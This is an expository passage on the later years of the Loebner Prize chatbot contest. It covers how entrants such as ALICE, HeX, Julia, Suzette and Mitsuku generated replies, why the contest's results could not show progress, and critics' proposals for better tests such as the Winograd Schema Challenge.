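In 2014 the AISB took over the contest, intending to hold it "in perpetuity" at Bletchley Park, where Turing had broken codes during the war, according to Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?*. Loebner died in 2016 and his funding ended. The AISB held two more contests at Bletchley in the old format, with four finalists, hidden humans and a panel of judges. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won both, told the BBC that the only spectators were usually "little old ladies on a day out" who had come to see the museum.

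In an unofficial announcement for 2019, the organiser called the traditional contest "unsustainable". It needed sponsors, and he thought none would pay for an event that so few people saw. Entrants had complained about the rules and the software, and the same few programs came back every year. He proposed an exhibition that would also accept programs built for a single task. Anyone who wanted a classic Turing test could still arrange one with some help from the organisers, but there would be no medal.

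The exhibition took place at Swansea University from 12 to 15 September 2019, with 17 programs and over 300 visitors. More than 200 schoolchildren came for workshops (AISB, 2019). Visitors knew they were talking to programs and voted for the ones they liked, as did a jury. Mitsuku won both main prizes, for the most human-like program and the best overall. There were no hidden humans for anyone to confuse with the programs, so the event was not a Turing test in any of the senses used before.

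Bawagan says no contest was held in 2020 because of the pandemic. Sponsorship was already a problem by then, so the pandemic may only have hastened the contest's end. By November 2020, the BBC's *Robot Bores* had called the Loebner Prize "now defunct". Worswick had already entered Mitsuku, renamed Kuki, in an online event where it talked to a Facebook program around the clock for two weeks while the public voted.

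## How the contest programs produced their replies

Programs in the Loebner contests had to answer sentences they could not understand. Most did this much as ELIZA had, by finding keywords in the judge's sentence and replying with text a person had written in advance, or with part of the sentence itself. The programs differed in where their prepared text came from, how much of it they stored, and how well they kept track of what had already been said.

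### Weintraub's echoes and jokes

Hutchens could find no description of how Joseph Weintraub's program worked, and suspected this was because Weintraub sold it commercially, but the transcripts give a fair idea. In 1991 a judge typed that it had been a long day, that it was time for some fun and that the weather was unpleasant, and then asked for a joke to lift the clouds. The program replied, "Everybody talks about the weather but nobody seems to do much about it." It then typed "Why do you need to tell me" and repeated the judge's remark about being ready for fun, changing "I" to "you", and ended with a groan.

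Shieber thinks "weather" or "clouds" triggered the first sentence, and that the second repeated the judge's sentence after a stock opening. If so, the program produced a joke without detecting that the judge had asked for one.

Echoing worked badly on some sentences. The same judge complained, "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?" The program swapped the pronouns throughout, and its reply ended "difficult for you aren't i?" It had no grammar for separating the statement from the request for agreement, "aren't you."

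When Weintraub's program did not echo the judge, it often typed a proverb or changed the subject. By 1995 it was also ending many replies with a question such as "How does that make you feel?" Hutchens guessed that these questions were meant to make judges respond to the program's remarks, and thought they rarely succeeded.

### Mauldin's Julia

Michael Mauldin, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, developed his program Julia in MUDs, text-based online games where players explore a world and type messages to one another. Julia logged in like any other player, gave directions and made conversation. Its conversations with players gave Mauldin years of practice material outside the contests. For the contests he linked prepared remarks in a network, so that using one made related remarks more likely to come next.

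Julia never won, partly because answers that suited a helpful game character could reveal that it was a program. In 1991 a judge asked its age, and it replied, "I am 1 year and 10 months old, Judge." This was correct, since Julia had gone online in January 1990. Before the next contest, Mauldin added a "contest mode" in which Julia claimed to be 21.

*A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her* includes a log of a player, renamed Barry, who flirted with Julia for 13 days in July 1992. He asked several times how Julia could answer so fast, and twice it replied that its map didn't seem to work. When he said he had no children, it replied, "But hockey is my topic...this will be a boring conversation otherwise." Barry answered with a joke about putting the puck in the net. Mauldin had written the hockey line for a contest with restricted topics, and it made no sense in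 a game.

The log is entertaining, but it is weak evidence that Julia could pass a test. Mauldin picked it and left out about half of the conversation, and nobody had asked Barry to look for a machine. Humphrys, who put a conversational program online as a student in 1989, thought that a real test of it needed strangers who did not expect a program. Loebner judges were strangers, but they knew they would be talking to programs.

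### Hutchens's month of work

Jason Hutchens gave himself one month, February 1996, to write a program that could win the contest. He argued that if it beat programs others had worked on for years, something was wrong with the contest. He avoided books on the subject and studied transcripts of every earlier contest. Judges nearly always ended questions with a question mark, and most questions began with "what", "where", "why" or a similar word. Long replies seemed more human than short ones. Word-for-word repetition was the clearest sign of a program.

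His program, HeX, took the judge's message one sentence at a time and tried these methods in order:

1. Look for keywords and type a prepared reply that it had not yet used.
2. Check for a common trick, such as a sum or a made-up word, and answer with a joke.
3. Generate a random sentence, and use it only if it met certain conditions, such as containing at least two keywords.
4. Fit part of the judge's sentence into one of hundreds of templates.
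5. If all of this failed, accuse the judge of bad grammar or something similar.
6. If it had run out of accusations, type a random sentence anyway.

HeX could also add a new subject of its own after a reply, and it had jokes for a judge who typed nothing.

The random sentences came from MegaHAL, a second program that Hutchens entered for fun and expected to finish last. It recorded which words followed each pair of words in its training text, which included old Loebner transcripts. If "sat" had followed "the cat" three times and "ran" had followed it once, MegaHAL would continue "the cat" with "sat" three times in four. Each short stretch of its replies resembles English, but the whole seldom means anything. One reply was "You start taking the subject?"

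HeX was more convincing. In Hutchens's sample conversation, a user typed "i am feeling great!" and HeX replied, "If you are feeling great, it's your business, mate!" This looks like a template with the user's words "feeling great" inserted. When asked what it did, HeX replied, "Well, I know what I do, but I refuse to tell you!" When asked why, it replied, "Does there have to be a reason?" Neither answer required any information about jobs.

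Hutchens deliberately made HeX bad-mannered. He had read an article in which the hidden human whom judges ranked highest in 1994 attributed his success to being irritable and rude. Hutchens also gave HeX his own personality and history so that its prepared replies would be consistent.

Hutchens wrote most of his essay before the contest, which he then won with HeX. His victory bears out his complaint that a month of work was enough to win. But he only had to beat the other programs, whose transcripts he could learn from, and he could win without convincing the judges that HeX was a person.

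### One rule in ALICE, from input to output

Richard Wallace's program ALICE won the Loebner Prize in 2000 and 2001, and once more a few years later. His paper *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.* describes about 41,000 rules, each of which pairs a pattern with a template. The pattern is a string of words that may include wildcards, which stand for any word or words. The template contains a reply or an instruction.

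Wallace wrote one rule for a request that Turing had used as an example in 1950, "Please write me a sonnet on the subject of the Forth Bridge." ALICE handles it as follows:

1. It discards the punctuation and ignores capital letters.
2. It finds a rule for "please". This rule supplies no reply, but removes the word and submits the rest of the sentence as if the judge had just typed it.
3. It compares the shortened sentence with its patterns, one word at a time. "Write me a sonnet" matches exactly, and a wildcard accepts the remaining seven words.
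4. It types the template, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Wallace copied this from Turing too.

A request for a sonnet about anything else would get the same answer. Resubmitting a simplified sentence also let Wallace write one reply for many wordings. The program turns "hi", "howdy" and "hola" into "hello", so only "hello" needs a reply.

Wallace read logs of online conversations and wrote replies, starting with the most common remarks for which ALICE had no specific reply. This was practical because people tend to type the same things to a chatbot. About 2,000 words accounted for 95% of the first words people typed to ALICE, and each was followed, on average, by fewer than two different words. Judges were harder to prepare for because they could deliberately ask something unusual.

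When an input matched only the most general pattern, ALICE replied with a randomly chosen "pickup line" such as "What's your sign?" Wallace once tested about 40 of these as ways to start a conversation. "What is your favorite movie?" led to the longest conversations, and a question about the causes of the First World War led to the shortest.

ALICE could also take its own last sentence into account. If it had just asked "Do you like movies?" and the judge typed "Yes", a special rule made it ask for the judge's favourite. Wallace considered this nearly enough, because in his experience most casual conversation is "stateless", meaning each reply depends only on the remark before it. Wilcox and Wilcox (2011), in *Suzette, the Most Human Computer*, replied that people who talk to ALICE have no choice but to talk this way. Their objection is a good one, because Wallace was generalising from conversations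 with a program that could barely use anything older than the last remark, so people had little reason to refer further back.

### Carpenter's borrowed sentences

Rollo Carpenter's program Jabberwacky (a different program from Jabberwock, the 2003 winner) stored what people typed to it and used their words in later conversations, rather than replies written by Carpenter. According to a description quoted in Grand Text Auto's *Jabberwacky* (2004), it used "only learnt material" and had no fixed rules for what to say.

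This method produces replies that sound human because people wrote them, but replies taken from different people can contradict each other. Suppose, for example, that the program once asked a visitor "Do you have any pets?" and the visitor answered "Yes, a very fat cat." Months later, a judge asks "Have you got a pet?" The program finds the similar question in its records and types the visitor's answer. When the judge then asks what the cat is called, the closest match may come from a different visitor, who said she was allergic to cats.

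Carpenter's later program Cleverbot drew on 45 million stored lines. Wilcox and Wilcox call the result a "contradictory mash-up" with no clear personality. With more stored lines, a program can more easily find one that fits the last question, but the lines it chooses may still contradict one another.

FRED, Robby Garner's 1995 entry, also matched new remarks with ones it had already seen, though Garner could teach it the answers. It told a judge that the band Nine Inch Nails had been on *Star Trek*. The judge asked which series it meant, and FRED replied, "No, he was a pirate." When the judge asked who was a pirate, it typed, "Harry Mudd, you know." That made sense, because Mudd is a character in *Star Trek*. But when the judge asked what Mudd had to do with Nine Inch Nails, FRED could only type, "You know don't you?"

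### Wilcox's topics and Mitsuku's many rules

Bruce Wilcox, who won with Suzette in 2010 and Rosette in 2011, designed the software, and his wife Sue wrote the characters' life stories and much of their conversation. They sorted their rules into topics. Wilcox (2014), in *Winning the Loebner's*, describes three main kinds of rule. A gambit is a remark the program can volunteer, a responder answers something the user types, and a rejoinder is a follow-up to the user's answer. He gives a short conversation about baseball, which works like this:

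| What the user types | What the program does | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I watched the A's strike out last night." | Recognises "strike" as a baseball word, finds no responder and uses the first gambit | "I love baseball." |
| "So do I." | Moves on to the next gambit | "Do you go to baseball games?" |
| "Yes." | Finds a rejoinder for people who answer yes | "Have you played on a real team?" |

The program's replies sound interested in the user's evening, but it can produce them without any information that the A's are a team or that striking out is bad. It would give the same first reply to someone who mentioned an umpire.

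If no ordinary rule matched, the program would "quibble", the Wilcoxes' word for stalling with a vague but relevant reply. *Making it Real* (Wilcox and Wilcox, 2013) gives the example of a rule that looks only for "does he". The question "does he like fruit" matches it, and one possible answer is "You'd have to ask him that." Quibbles made up 18% of the rules in Angela, their talking-cat chatbot, which came second in the 2012 contest.

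Wilcox's patterns could refer to groups of words, so one rule covered "I like elephants" and the same remark about any other animal. ALICE's language, AIML, matched individual words and needed a separate rule for each animal. Steve Worswick used AIML for Mitsuku, which he began in 2005, so Mitsuku would give a specific answer to "I like elephants" only if he had written a rule for elephants. Otherwise it would give a more general answer.

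This helps explain why Mitsuku had about 220,000 rules by 2014, whereas Suzette had won with about 16,000. The numbers cannot be compared directly, because one of Wilcox's rules could replace hundreds in AIML. Wilcox considered Mitsuku his most dangerous rival and credited its strength to the years Worswick had spent testing and refining it. Mitsuku won in 2013, and Wilcox's Rose came third. Rose was unfinished and had technical failures, so the result is weak evidence of which method was better.

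### Giving the judge less to test

Programmers could also improve their chances by reducing the number of useful questions a judge had time to ask. One way was to imitate slow human typing, which also made the program look human. Hutchens mentions an entrant whose program typed so slowly that a judge could ask only one or two questions. In three exchanges from 1991 that Shieber prints, Weintraub's reply is time-stamped 61 to 85 seconds after the judge's message. At an average of 75 seconds, a seven-minute conversation would contain at most five replies.

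Programs also led the conversation by asking questions. A judge who is answering a question about baseball is not testing the program, and the answer is easier to predict than a question the judge might ask. Wilcox recommends asking questions with yes-or-no answers or a choice of two, but not too many in a row, because that looks suspicious. He also prepares an answer to every question his programs ask, since people often ask the same question back.

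Thomas Whalen, whose program played a cleaner in 1995, found that judges were reluctant to discuss the subjects it raised and introduced their own. They also disliked the reply "I don't know" and were more willing to accept an irrelevant one. This helps explain, as Whalen believed, why Weintraub's joking program beat his, which had a more consistent character.

A persona can give a program a believable reason for not knowing things. Suzette's persona was at one stage an art student in Hawaii who was really a clone with implanted memories. Her creators found the story confusing, but the clone's failing memories explained the gaps in her knowledge. Eugene Goostman, the program in the 2014 dispute, had the persona of a teenage boy.

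### Shieber's case against the whimsical program

Shieber argues that some personas make it impossible to catch a program failing. A program that claims to discuss dry martinis has failed if it cannot say what gin is made of, but Weintraub had promised whimsical conversation, so his program's nonsense did not count as failure. A judge could still take an apt reply as a sign of a person.

Shieber calls such an entry "unfalsifiable" and points out that PARRY's paranoia gave it the same protection. He also compares the entry to Racter, a program that generated free verse, since nobody can prove a line of free verse wrong. He thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding a loophole in the rules, and did not consider it cheating.

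The argument is right about the loophole but slightly overstates its effect. Half of the judges in 1991 called Weintraub's program a machine, and so did nearly all of the audience. People can notice that a joker never makes sense, even if no single reply proves it is a machine. A persona does make each bad reply weaker evidence, and invented numbers can illustrate by how much.

Suppose a program gives irrelevant replies half of the time. If a person discussing martinis gives them only 2% of the time, an irrelevant reply is 25 times as likely from the program as from the person. If a whimsical person gives them 25% of the time, an irrelevant reply is only twice as likely from the program. A judge would then need about five irrelevant replies in a row to have evidence as strong as a single one gives in the martini conversation, assuming the replies are independent. In a seven-minute conversation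 with a slow typist, the judge might get only five replies in total.

### Asking the same thing twice

Repeating a question was among the simplest ways to expose a program. In an example from Wilcox, someone asks ALICE whether it saw *Star Wars*, and it replies, "Sorry I can't see anything right now. My eye is off." It gives the same reply when asked about *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*. The reply is odd even the first time, because the rule responds to "did you see" and ignores the film, and repeating it makes it worse. ALICE has no mechanism to stop it from reusing a template.

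A new player called Lara recognised Julia in a similar way. At first she took it for a boring hockey fan, though it puzzled her that Julia had never heard of the Stanley Cup, ice hockey's best-known trophy. She wondered whether Julia had a disability, much as Colby's psychiatrists had looked for symptoms in PARRY's mistakes. After an interview about Julia, Lara talked to it again and realised within about ten minutes that it was a program, because it kept asking the same questions.

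To avoid repeating themselves, the programs kept a record of the conversation. HeX marked prepared replies as used. Wilcox's software normally disabled a rule once it had produced a reply, and also checked whether the user had repeated anything from the last 20 exchanges. In 2010, a judge asked Wilcox's program Suzette whom it was voting for, meaning in the election for governor of California, and kept asking when it avoided the question. The check for repetition triggered angry and then bored replies, which convinced him that Suzette was human.

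The program had only detected that he was repeating himself, and it never told him how it would vote. Repeating a question is a good test of whether a program keeps a record, but not of whether it understands the question.

### Referring to something earlier

People constantly use words such as "it", "that" and "why", which make sense only in relation to what came before. In 1995 a judge asked Weintraub's program what one of its remarks meant, and it replied with a proverb and "Why do you ask?" When the judge typed "Ask what?", the program asked whether men were better than women. It could pick words out of the judge's latest message, but "Ask what?" contained almost nothing to pick out, and the program had no way to connect the phrase with its own question.

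ALICE could handle some replies of this kind because it stored its last sentence. An author could also write rules that recorded what a pronoun referred to, so that after ALICE mentioned Mark Twain, "he" meant Twain. But each link needed its own instruction, and ALICE usually failed to resolve references to something said several exchanges earlier.

Wilcox wrote rules that kept a subject active for longer. After a program mentioned that it lived in a shared house in San Francisco, it could interpret "You like?" as a question about the house for the next five exchanges, but not after that. A person would also lose track eventually, but would probably ask what the judge meant.

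### Horses, tanks and steel girders

Wilcox and Wilcox advise judges to ask questions that depend on understanding. A judge might ask how a horse and a Sherman tank are alike, or what happens if you pour a lot of water onto a flat table. Factual questions are less useful, because a machine can look up the answers, and a program will get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing.

Programmers could prepare for some kinds of reasoning. The contest's selection questions included puzzles about height, such as whether Mary or Jim is shorter if Tom is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Jim. Wilcox wrote three rules for these. One stored each comparison as a separate fact. Another treated "shorter" as the reverse of "taller" and found Jim. The third answered questions about who was the tallest.

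This is real reasoning, but it only works for comparisons that fit the rules. Answering the question about the horse and the tank requires knowing what each is for, and nobody could write an answer for every such pair, since just 1,000 objects make 499,500 pairs. To answer without a prepared reply, a program would need general facts about objects and a method of combining them. For the spilled water, it would also need some information about how liquids behave.

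A judge could also use nonsense to test whether a program could tell that a sentence had no meaning. Hutchens planned for made-up words by giving HeX a template. If a judge asked "What is a glooble?", HeX could reply that it didn't know what a glooble was. A person would say the same, but the template copied whatever followed "What is", so HeX might also claim not to know what a spoon was if it had no stored answer about spoons.

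Wilcox's software had a dictionary, which can distinguish a real word like "spoon" from an invented one like "glooble". The dictionary was less help with absurd sentences made of ordinary words. Some people tested his programs with sentences like "I ate a steel girder for lunch". A program that matched only "ate" and "lunch" might well ask whether it tasted good. In 2011, Wilcox was still hoping to make his programs react properly to such sentences.

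## Whether the contest measured progress

Loebner expected a yearly contest to show how far artificial intelligence had come. Between 1991 and 2019 programmers added topics, rules and millions of stored sentences to their entries, so the results should show some improvement if the contest tracked the state of the art. Most of the results can't show whether programs improved, because each year's medal went to the best program entered, however good it was.

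### What happens to the ranks when every program improves

Suppose the same four programs enter two years running, and a perfect instrument could score how human each party seems, from 0 to 100.

| Party | Score, first year | Rank, first year | Score, second year | Rank, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden human | 90 | 1 | 90 | 1 |
| Program A | 30 | 2 | 60 | 2 |
| Program B | 25 | 3 | 55 | 3 |
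| Program C | 15 | 4 | 45 | 4 |
| Program D | 10 | 5 | 40 | 5 |

Every program gained 30 points, and Program A halved its distance from the human, but the ranks are the same in both years. They would also be the same if every program had lost five points. A rank changes only when one participant overtakes another, so Program A could score as high as 89 and still rank second. If Program A's author then retired, Program B could win the next medal with a lower score than Program A had.

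Mitsuku's record shows the problem. It won in 2013, and according to VentureBeat it came fourth in 2014 and second in 2015 before winning again in 2016. Steve Worswick had been refining the program since 2005, so it is unlikely to have become much worse in 2014 and then recovered. More probably, Bruce Wilcox's Rose, which was unfinished in 2013, had improved, or a new set of judges had different tastes. The ranks fit both explanations equally well.

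### Comparing scores from different years

Some hosts published more than ranks, but they changed the task so often that the numbers are hard to put together.

| Year | Winning program | Published result | How the judges met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Weintraub's program | 5 of 10 judges called it human | One topic, no trick questions |
| 2003 | Jabberwock | Average of 1.928 on a scale from 0 to 5 | Any topic, five minutes |
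| 2008 | Elbot | 3 of 12 judges took it for the human | Beside a human, five minutes for both |
| 2011 | Rosette | No judge fooled out of 4, mean rank 1.5 | Beside a human, 25 minutes for both |
| 2016 | Mitsuku | Mean rank 1.25 | Beside a human, 25 minutes for both |

The share of judges fooled fell from 50% in 1991 to 25% in 2008 and none in 2011. This doesn't show that chatbots got worse, because the test also became harder. The 1991 judges had to stay on one topic and avoid trickery, while the 2011 judges could ask anything and had a person on the same screen for comparison.

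Even under identical conditions, these figures would not prove a change. With so few judges, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 19% to 81% for 1991, from 5% to 57% for 2008 and from 0% to 60% for 2011. A program with a constant 30% chance of fooling each judge could easily have produced all three results.

The mean ranks for 2011 and 2016 only measure how far the judges agreed on which of that year's programs was best, so they don't show whether programs improved between those years, even though both finals had four programs. The 2003 ratings, which included humans, would have been the most useful if later hosts had kept the scale. Colby had used a rating scale this way to compare PARRY2 with its predecessor.

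Organisers chose finalists using questions that were closer to an exam, but the results are no easier to compare from year to year. Mitsuku scored 90% in the qualifying round in 2016 and 63% (25 out of 40) in 2018, but the 2018 questions may just have been harder.

The marking was also uneven. When the organisers asked in 2018 who said "I have a dream", Tutor received 2 marks for replying "Sorry, I'm not sure who" and Momo received 1 for "I don't know who", according to the transcripts that Martin compiled. Momo received full marks for answering "Toronto" when asked where one should look for love. Tutor finished only two marks ahead of Mitsuku, which went on to win the final, so a few decisions like these could have reversed their order.

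Repeating the questions would have created a different problem, because a higher score might have reflected better preparation. In 2011 the University of Exeter published the previous year's list and told entrants to expect similar questions. A puzzle about whether John or Sue was shorter became one about whether Steve or Jane was youngest. A programmer who had read the first could write a rule that solved the second.

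### A former champion tries again

The best evidence that the programs improved comes from the 2011 selection round, because Richard Wallace's ALICE, which had already won the contest three times, took part. Voters compared the nine programs' answers to each question and chose four.

Rosette, the new champion, received 18.01% of the votes, and ALICE, the former champion, received 6.96%. If everyone used all four of their votes, they chose Rosette's answer 72% of the time and ALICE's 28% of the time. Picking four of the nine answers at random would have selected each program's answer 44% of the time, so ALICE did worse than chance against the newer field and Rosette did much better.

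The comparison is limited because the questions tested facts and short-term memory, which suited Wilcox's software better than Wallace's, and because Wallace may have altered ALICE since its victories. There were also no human answers among the nine, so the votes don't show how close Rosette came to answering like a person.

The organisers could have made comparisons between years routine by entering the same old program, unchanged, every year. If its average rating rose from 20 to 30 out of 100, the judges must have become more generous or the task easier, and the organisers could have discounted a similar rise in other programs' ratings. Jones and Bergen later included ELIZA in their experiment to check that judges were paying attention, and ELIZA could have served as the contest's baseline for three decades.

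In the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for university teams building conversational programs, customers rated their conversations. Amazon reported an average rating of 3.2 for the 2018 semifinals, 10% higher than in 2017. The customers knew they were talking to machines, so the ratings measured how much they liked the conversations, not how human the programs seemed. Their expectations may also have changed between the two years.

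### Epstein's verdict on twenty-five years

In a speech later on the day of the 1991 contest, its organiser, Robert Epstein, said he had learned that "little progress has been made in the last twenty-five years", meaning since ELIZA (quoted by Shieber). He still partly held this view in a later book by him and colleagues, where he wrote that conversational programs had, by some measures, made "relatively little progress since ELIZA".

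The organisers could have tested this claim directly by connecting ELIZA, which they had used in their interviews with the judges, to one of the contest terminals. The judges would then have ranked it against its six successors.

Shieber agreed that the entrants relied on ELIZA's tricks, but he denied that they represented the field. He wrote that most researchers in artificial intelligence had stayed away because they had learned how hard conversation was and knew that trying to win the prize would not advance their work. Since the 1960s the field had produced many small results, but nobody could combine them into a program that could hold a conversation.

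Shieber was right that six programs whose developers chose to enter are a poor sample of a whole science. But if, as his defence allows, a science can progress for decades without improving anyone's conversational program, it is hard for an outsider to tell whether it is progressing at all. Shieber answered that researchers already measured themselves on narrower tasks, such as transcribing speech or retrieving facts from a database, where they could count the errors.

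### Bigger springs

Shieber's wider argument against the contest compares it with a successful prize. In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered money for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight, and a team led by Paul MacCready won the prize in 1977. Shieber thought it succeeded because its purpose was clear and the task was just beyond the technology of the time. He argued that the Loebner Prize met neither condition.

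According to its application form, the contest was meant to further "the scientific understanding of complex human behavior". Shieber found nothing in the design that served this aim. He also rejected publicity as a justification, because the coverage raised false hopes. The organisers had told a newspaper in 1991 that they were "confident" a system would pass within 10 to 20 years. Twenty years later, at the contest in Exeter, all four judges identified the computer in every round.

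Limiting each program to one topic also defeated the original purpose of Turing's test, because people have reason to call a machine intelligent if it can converse on any subject, not if it can discuss only dry martinis. The limit did not make the job easier in any useful way. Shieber compares it to asking Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical calculators, for a machine that multiplies only even numbers, which would have been as hard to build as one that multiplies any numbers. The organisers dropped the restriction a year after his article appeared. This resolved his complaint but made the goal even harder to reach.

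To show how a distant goal affects a contest, Shieber imagines a prize founded in 1492 for the highest human-powered flight, with a yearly contest and a guaranteed winner. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, in a year, so everyone builds bigger springs. After 25 years, the committee's head announces that human flight has made little progress because people are still manufacturing springs. Meanwhile, others have been studying anatomy and bird flight, but their work wouldn't have helped anyone jump higher.

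Shieber added a postscript about the 1992 contest, which attracted three programs, down from six the year before. Joseph Weintraub won again, with "men vs. women" as his program's topic. Shieber wrote that "bigger springs had prevailed".

Later events mostly support him. Jason Hutchens won in 1996 after a month's work on jokes and templates. He also entered MegaHAL, which chose each word based on the few before it. The language models that eventually passed the Turing test also predict what comes next, though they learn from vastly more writing and take much more of the conversation into account. MegaHAL was perhaps the nearest thing to an airfoil in the contest, but Hutchens did not expect it to win. The prize went each year to the best performance on the day, so he had little reason to spend his month on MegaHAL instead of the jokes.

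### Loebner's reply

The computer science journal *Communications of the ACM* published Shieber's article in 1994 and printed a reply by Loebner in the same issue. Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) quotes much of the reply. Loebner wrote that his main purpose had been to develop the Turing test. People had discussed the test for decades, but in his view no one had formally tried it before 1991, and many practical questions about it had never come up.

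This overlooks Colby and Hilf's 1972 test, although their judges only read transcripts. But Loebner was right that running a test exposes problems that discussion does not. His organisers had to decide how many humans to include, whether to show typing errors, and how to pair the parties fairly.

The contest's organisers were less good at passing on what they learned. Former entrants told the reporter for Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) that each host formed a new committee and started from scratch. They blamed Loebner for interfering. He denied it, and in a letter to the magazine he cited the disorganised 2002 contest as proof that he had not been in charge.

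Loebner also thought Shieber had drawn the wrong lesson from the springs. He argued that because the contest would be held every year with a guaranteed prize, an entrant could spend as long as necessary on an airfoil and enter when it was ready. The annual schedule did allow this, but the prize did nothing to support the work. Someone who spent ten years on a better method would earn nothing from the contest until the method beat that year's best springs.

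He added that research on springs might have been worthwhile anyway, joking that better springs would have spared Mozart, who complained that the mail coach to Vienna in 1781 hurt his backside. His point about by-products is reasonable. AIML, the language Wallace developed for ALICE, gave other hobbyists a way to build chatbots, and Worswick used it to build Mitsuku.

Loebner was not embarrassed by primitive winners, because "their inadequacies are incentives for others to enter the contest". He was largely right that others would enter. Only three programs competed in 1992, but programmers submitted more than 40 in 2002, 13 in 2011 and 17 in 2019. The additional entrants did not bring a new kind of program, however. In 2002 Loebner told Salon's reporter that the entries were "pretty gruesome", and he had not read the previous year's transcripts.

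Shieber later edited an anthology of writings on the Turing test. In *The Turing Test*, a review of the anthology, Rapaport remarks that the book does not discuss Loebner or his competition.

### Dennett's school figures

Daniel Dennett, who chaired the committee for the second, third and fourth contests, told Shieber that the prize would reveal little about artificial intelligence for a long time, but might reveal some "non-negligible things about social psychology" in the meantime. Shieber objected that nobody had designed the contest as a controlled experiment, and that there was already plenty of research on how people behave when they communicate by computer.

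Both had a point. The contest usefully showed that a judge could mistake a woman for a machine because she knew so much about Shakespeare. But this was a single case, and no one varied how much she knew to see whether the judges' verdicts changed. Colby learned more about judges by replacing PARRY's replies with random ones and keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

Dennett also wanted to make the contest a better test of machines. He and Daniel Bobrow proposed a qualifying round modelled on the "school figures" that skaters used to trace before they performed freely. Programs would have to work out what pronouns referred to and follow arguments with an unstated premise, such as "Socrates is a man, so he will die." Only those that did well would go on to entertain the public. Loebner rejected the idea, and Dennett resigned.

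Dennett said that passing the test as it stood took "too much Disney and not enough science". He told Salon that nobody would enter a Ferrari in a race down a mountain if the first car to drive over the cliff could win. The reporter, John Sundman, thought this was snobbery, and that researchers who had promised intelligent machines disliked a contest that showed they had none. Sundman pointed out that a laboratory with a good program risked only embarrassment. But the laboratory would also have had to spend time on typing delays and jokes, which is what Dennett objected to.

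The later selection rounds came close to Dennett's proposal, except that a program could fail the hard questions and still reach the final. In 2018 the two leading programs, Tutor and Mitsuku, both failed the pronoun questions but qualified on easier ones. Asked what may be eaten if a chicken roosts with a fox, Tutor declined to answer because the matter was "only hypothetical", and Mitsuku asked whether it was part of a car. A strict version of the round would have admitted Momo and perhaps no other entrant, and in many years it would have left the organisers without a final. Loebner could hardly have accepted that, since he had insisted on a contest and a prize every year.

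### Minsky offers a prize for ending the prize

Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, wanted the contest to stop. In 1995 he noticed that, under its rules, unauthorised use of the name "Loebner Competition" could lead to the prize being revoked. He posted a message on two internet discussion groups, hoping somebody would break the rule and end an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". He offered $100 to the first person who got Loebner to revoke the prize.

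Loebner first replied that the best way to make him stop was to win. A few days later he argued that Minsky was a co-sponsor, because the contest would end when a program won the gold medal and Minsky would then owe the program's author $100. Loebner announced this in a press release and listed Minsky as a co-sponsor for years. His argument works only if a prize that has been won counts as one its founder has revoked, but Minsky had given everyone permission to use the name of his offer in advertising.

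In his message, Minsky called the contest unproductive but gave no argument. Neil Bishop, who organised the 2002 contest, told Salon that researchers like Minsky had little respect for imitating people and expected machines to reach understanding another way. That objection is close to Shieber's, but Shieber had explained why the contest would reward the wrong work.

### Proposals for a better test

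Shieber did not think that adjusting the rules could fix the contest. He pointed to the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of language-processing tests funded by the American defence research agency. Entrants had gradually turned to keyword-spotting and template-matching because those methods scored well on the limited task. He concluded that a test of behaviour would either be too hard or reward tricks.

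Shieber proposed an occasional award for particular discoveries, whether or not they helped anyone win a Turing test that year. Technical researchers would check each result, and a committee of eminent people from several fields would decide on the award. Loebner replied that he looked forward "with great anticipation to The Shieber Prize".

Such an award could have supported work on an airfoil long before it flew. It would not have measured progress, however, and it would have relied on experts to recognise an important idea early. Shieber's own later judgment suggests how difficult that is. Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, summarises five principles for prizes that Shieber set out in 2016:

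- Organisers should give the award only when somebody deserves it.
- They should apply the spirit of the rules.
- The public should be able to inspect the results.
- The winner should meet an absolute standard, and not merely beat the other entrants.
- The goal should lie beyond current technology, but within reach.

The annual bronze medal broke the first and fourth of Shieber's five principles. The silver and gold medals set an absolute standard, but Shieber considered the full Turing test much too hard, and he thought no prize for general artificial intelligence could satisfy all five principles in the near future. He told Science (2015) that a prize with a badly chosen goal would be like one for space flight in da Vinci's time. Jones and Bergen later reported that language models had passed a three-party test. Their test was easier than the unlimited one Shieber had in mind, but the goal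 was evidently closer in 2016 than in 1991.

Other critics wanted to widen the test. David Powers, who had hosted the contest in Australia, found "no evidence of understanding" in the programs. In *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize* (1998), he suggested adding sound and vision, on the theory that words get their meaning from their connection to things a system can perceive. This might have ruled out programs that only manipulated text, but it would have made an already distant goal harder to reach.

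Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016), in *Beyond the Turing Test*, called the usual form of the test "highly gameable" and proposed replacing it with a set of "Turing Championships". Possible events included school science exams, questions about films and videos, and building something from a bag of parts. Separate scores would show more about a program's abilities than one verdict, and a program could not use a persona to avoid an exam question.

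The computer scientist Hector Levesque had already proposed one of the candidates, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2011. It was named after Terry Winograd, who supplied the original example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they advocated violence." "They" means the demonstrators, but if "feared" replaces "advocated", it means the councilmen. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about what councils and demonstrators usually want to tell who "they" are.

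As Cohn explains, writers of these questions had to avoid easy clues. "The men ate the burgers because they were hungry" is unsuitable because burgers are never hungry. A sentence about a motorcycle overtaking a bicycle because it was going fast is also unsuitable, because a program could count how often "motorcycle" and "fast" appear together on the web. With a proper schema, a program that guesses will be right half the time, and it gains nothing by joking or changing the subject. Live Science described plans for a yearly competition with a prize.

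At the 2016 competition, no program did well enough on a first round of ordinary pronoun questions to reach the schemas. By about 2020, the best language models answered around 90% of a standard set of 273 schemas correctly. They had learned from statistical patterns in text, which the designers had expected to be of little use. Cohn cites researchers who then called for more probing tests.

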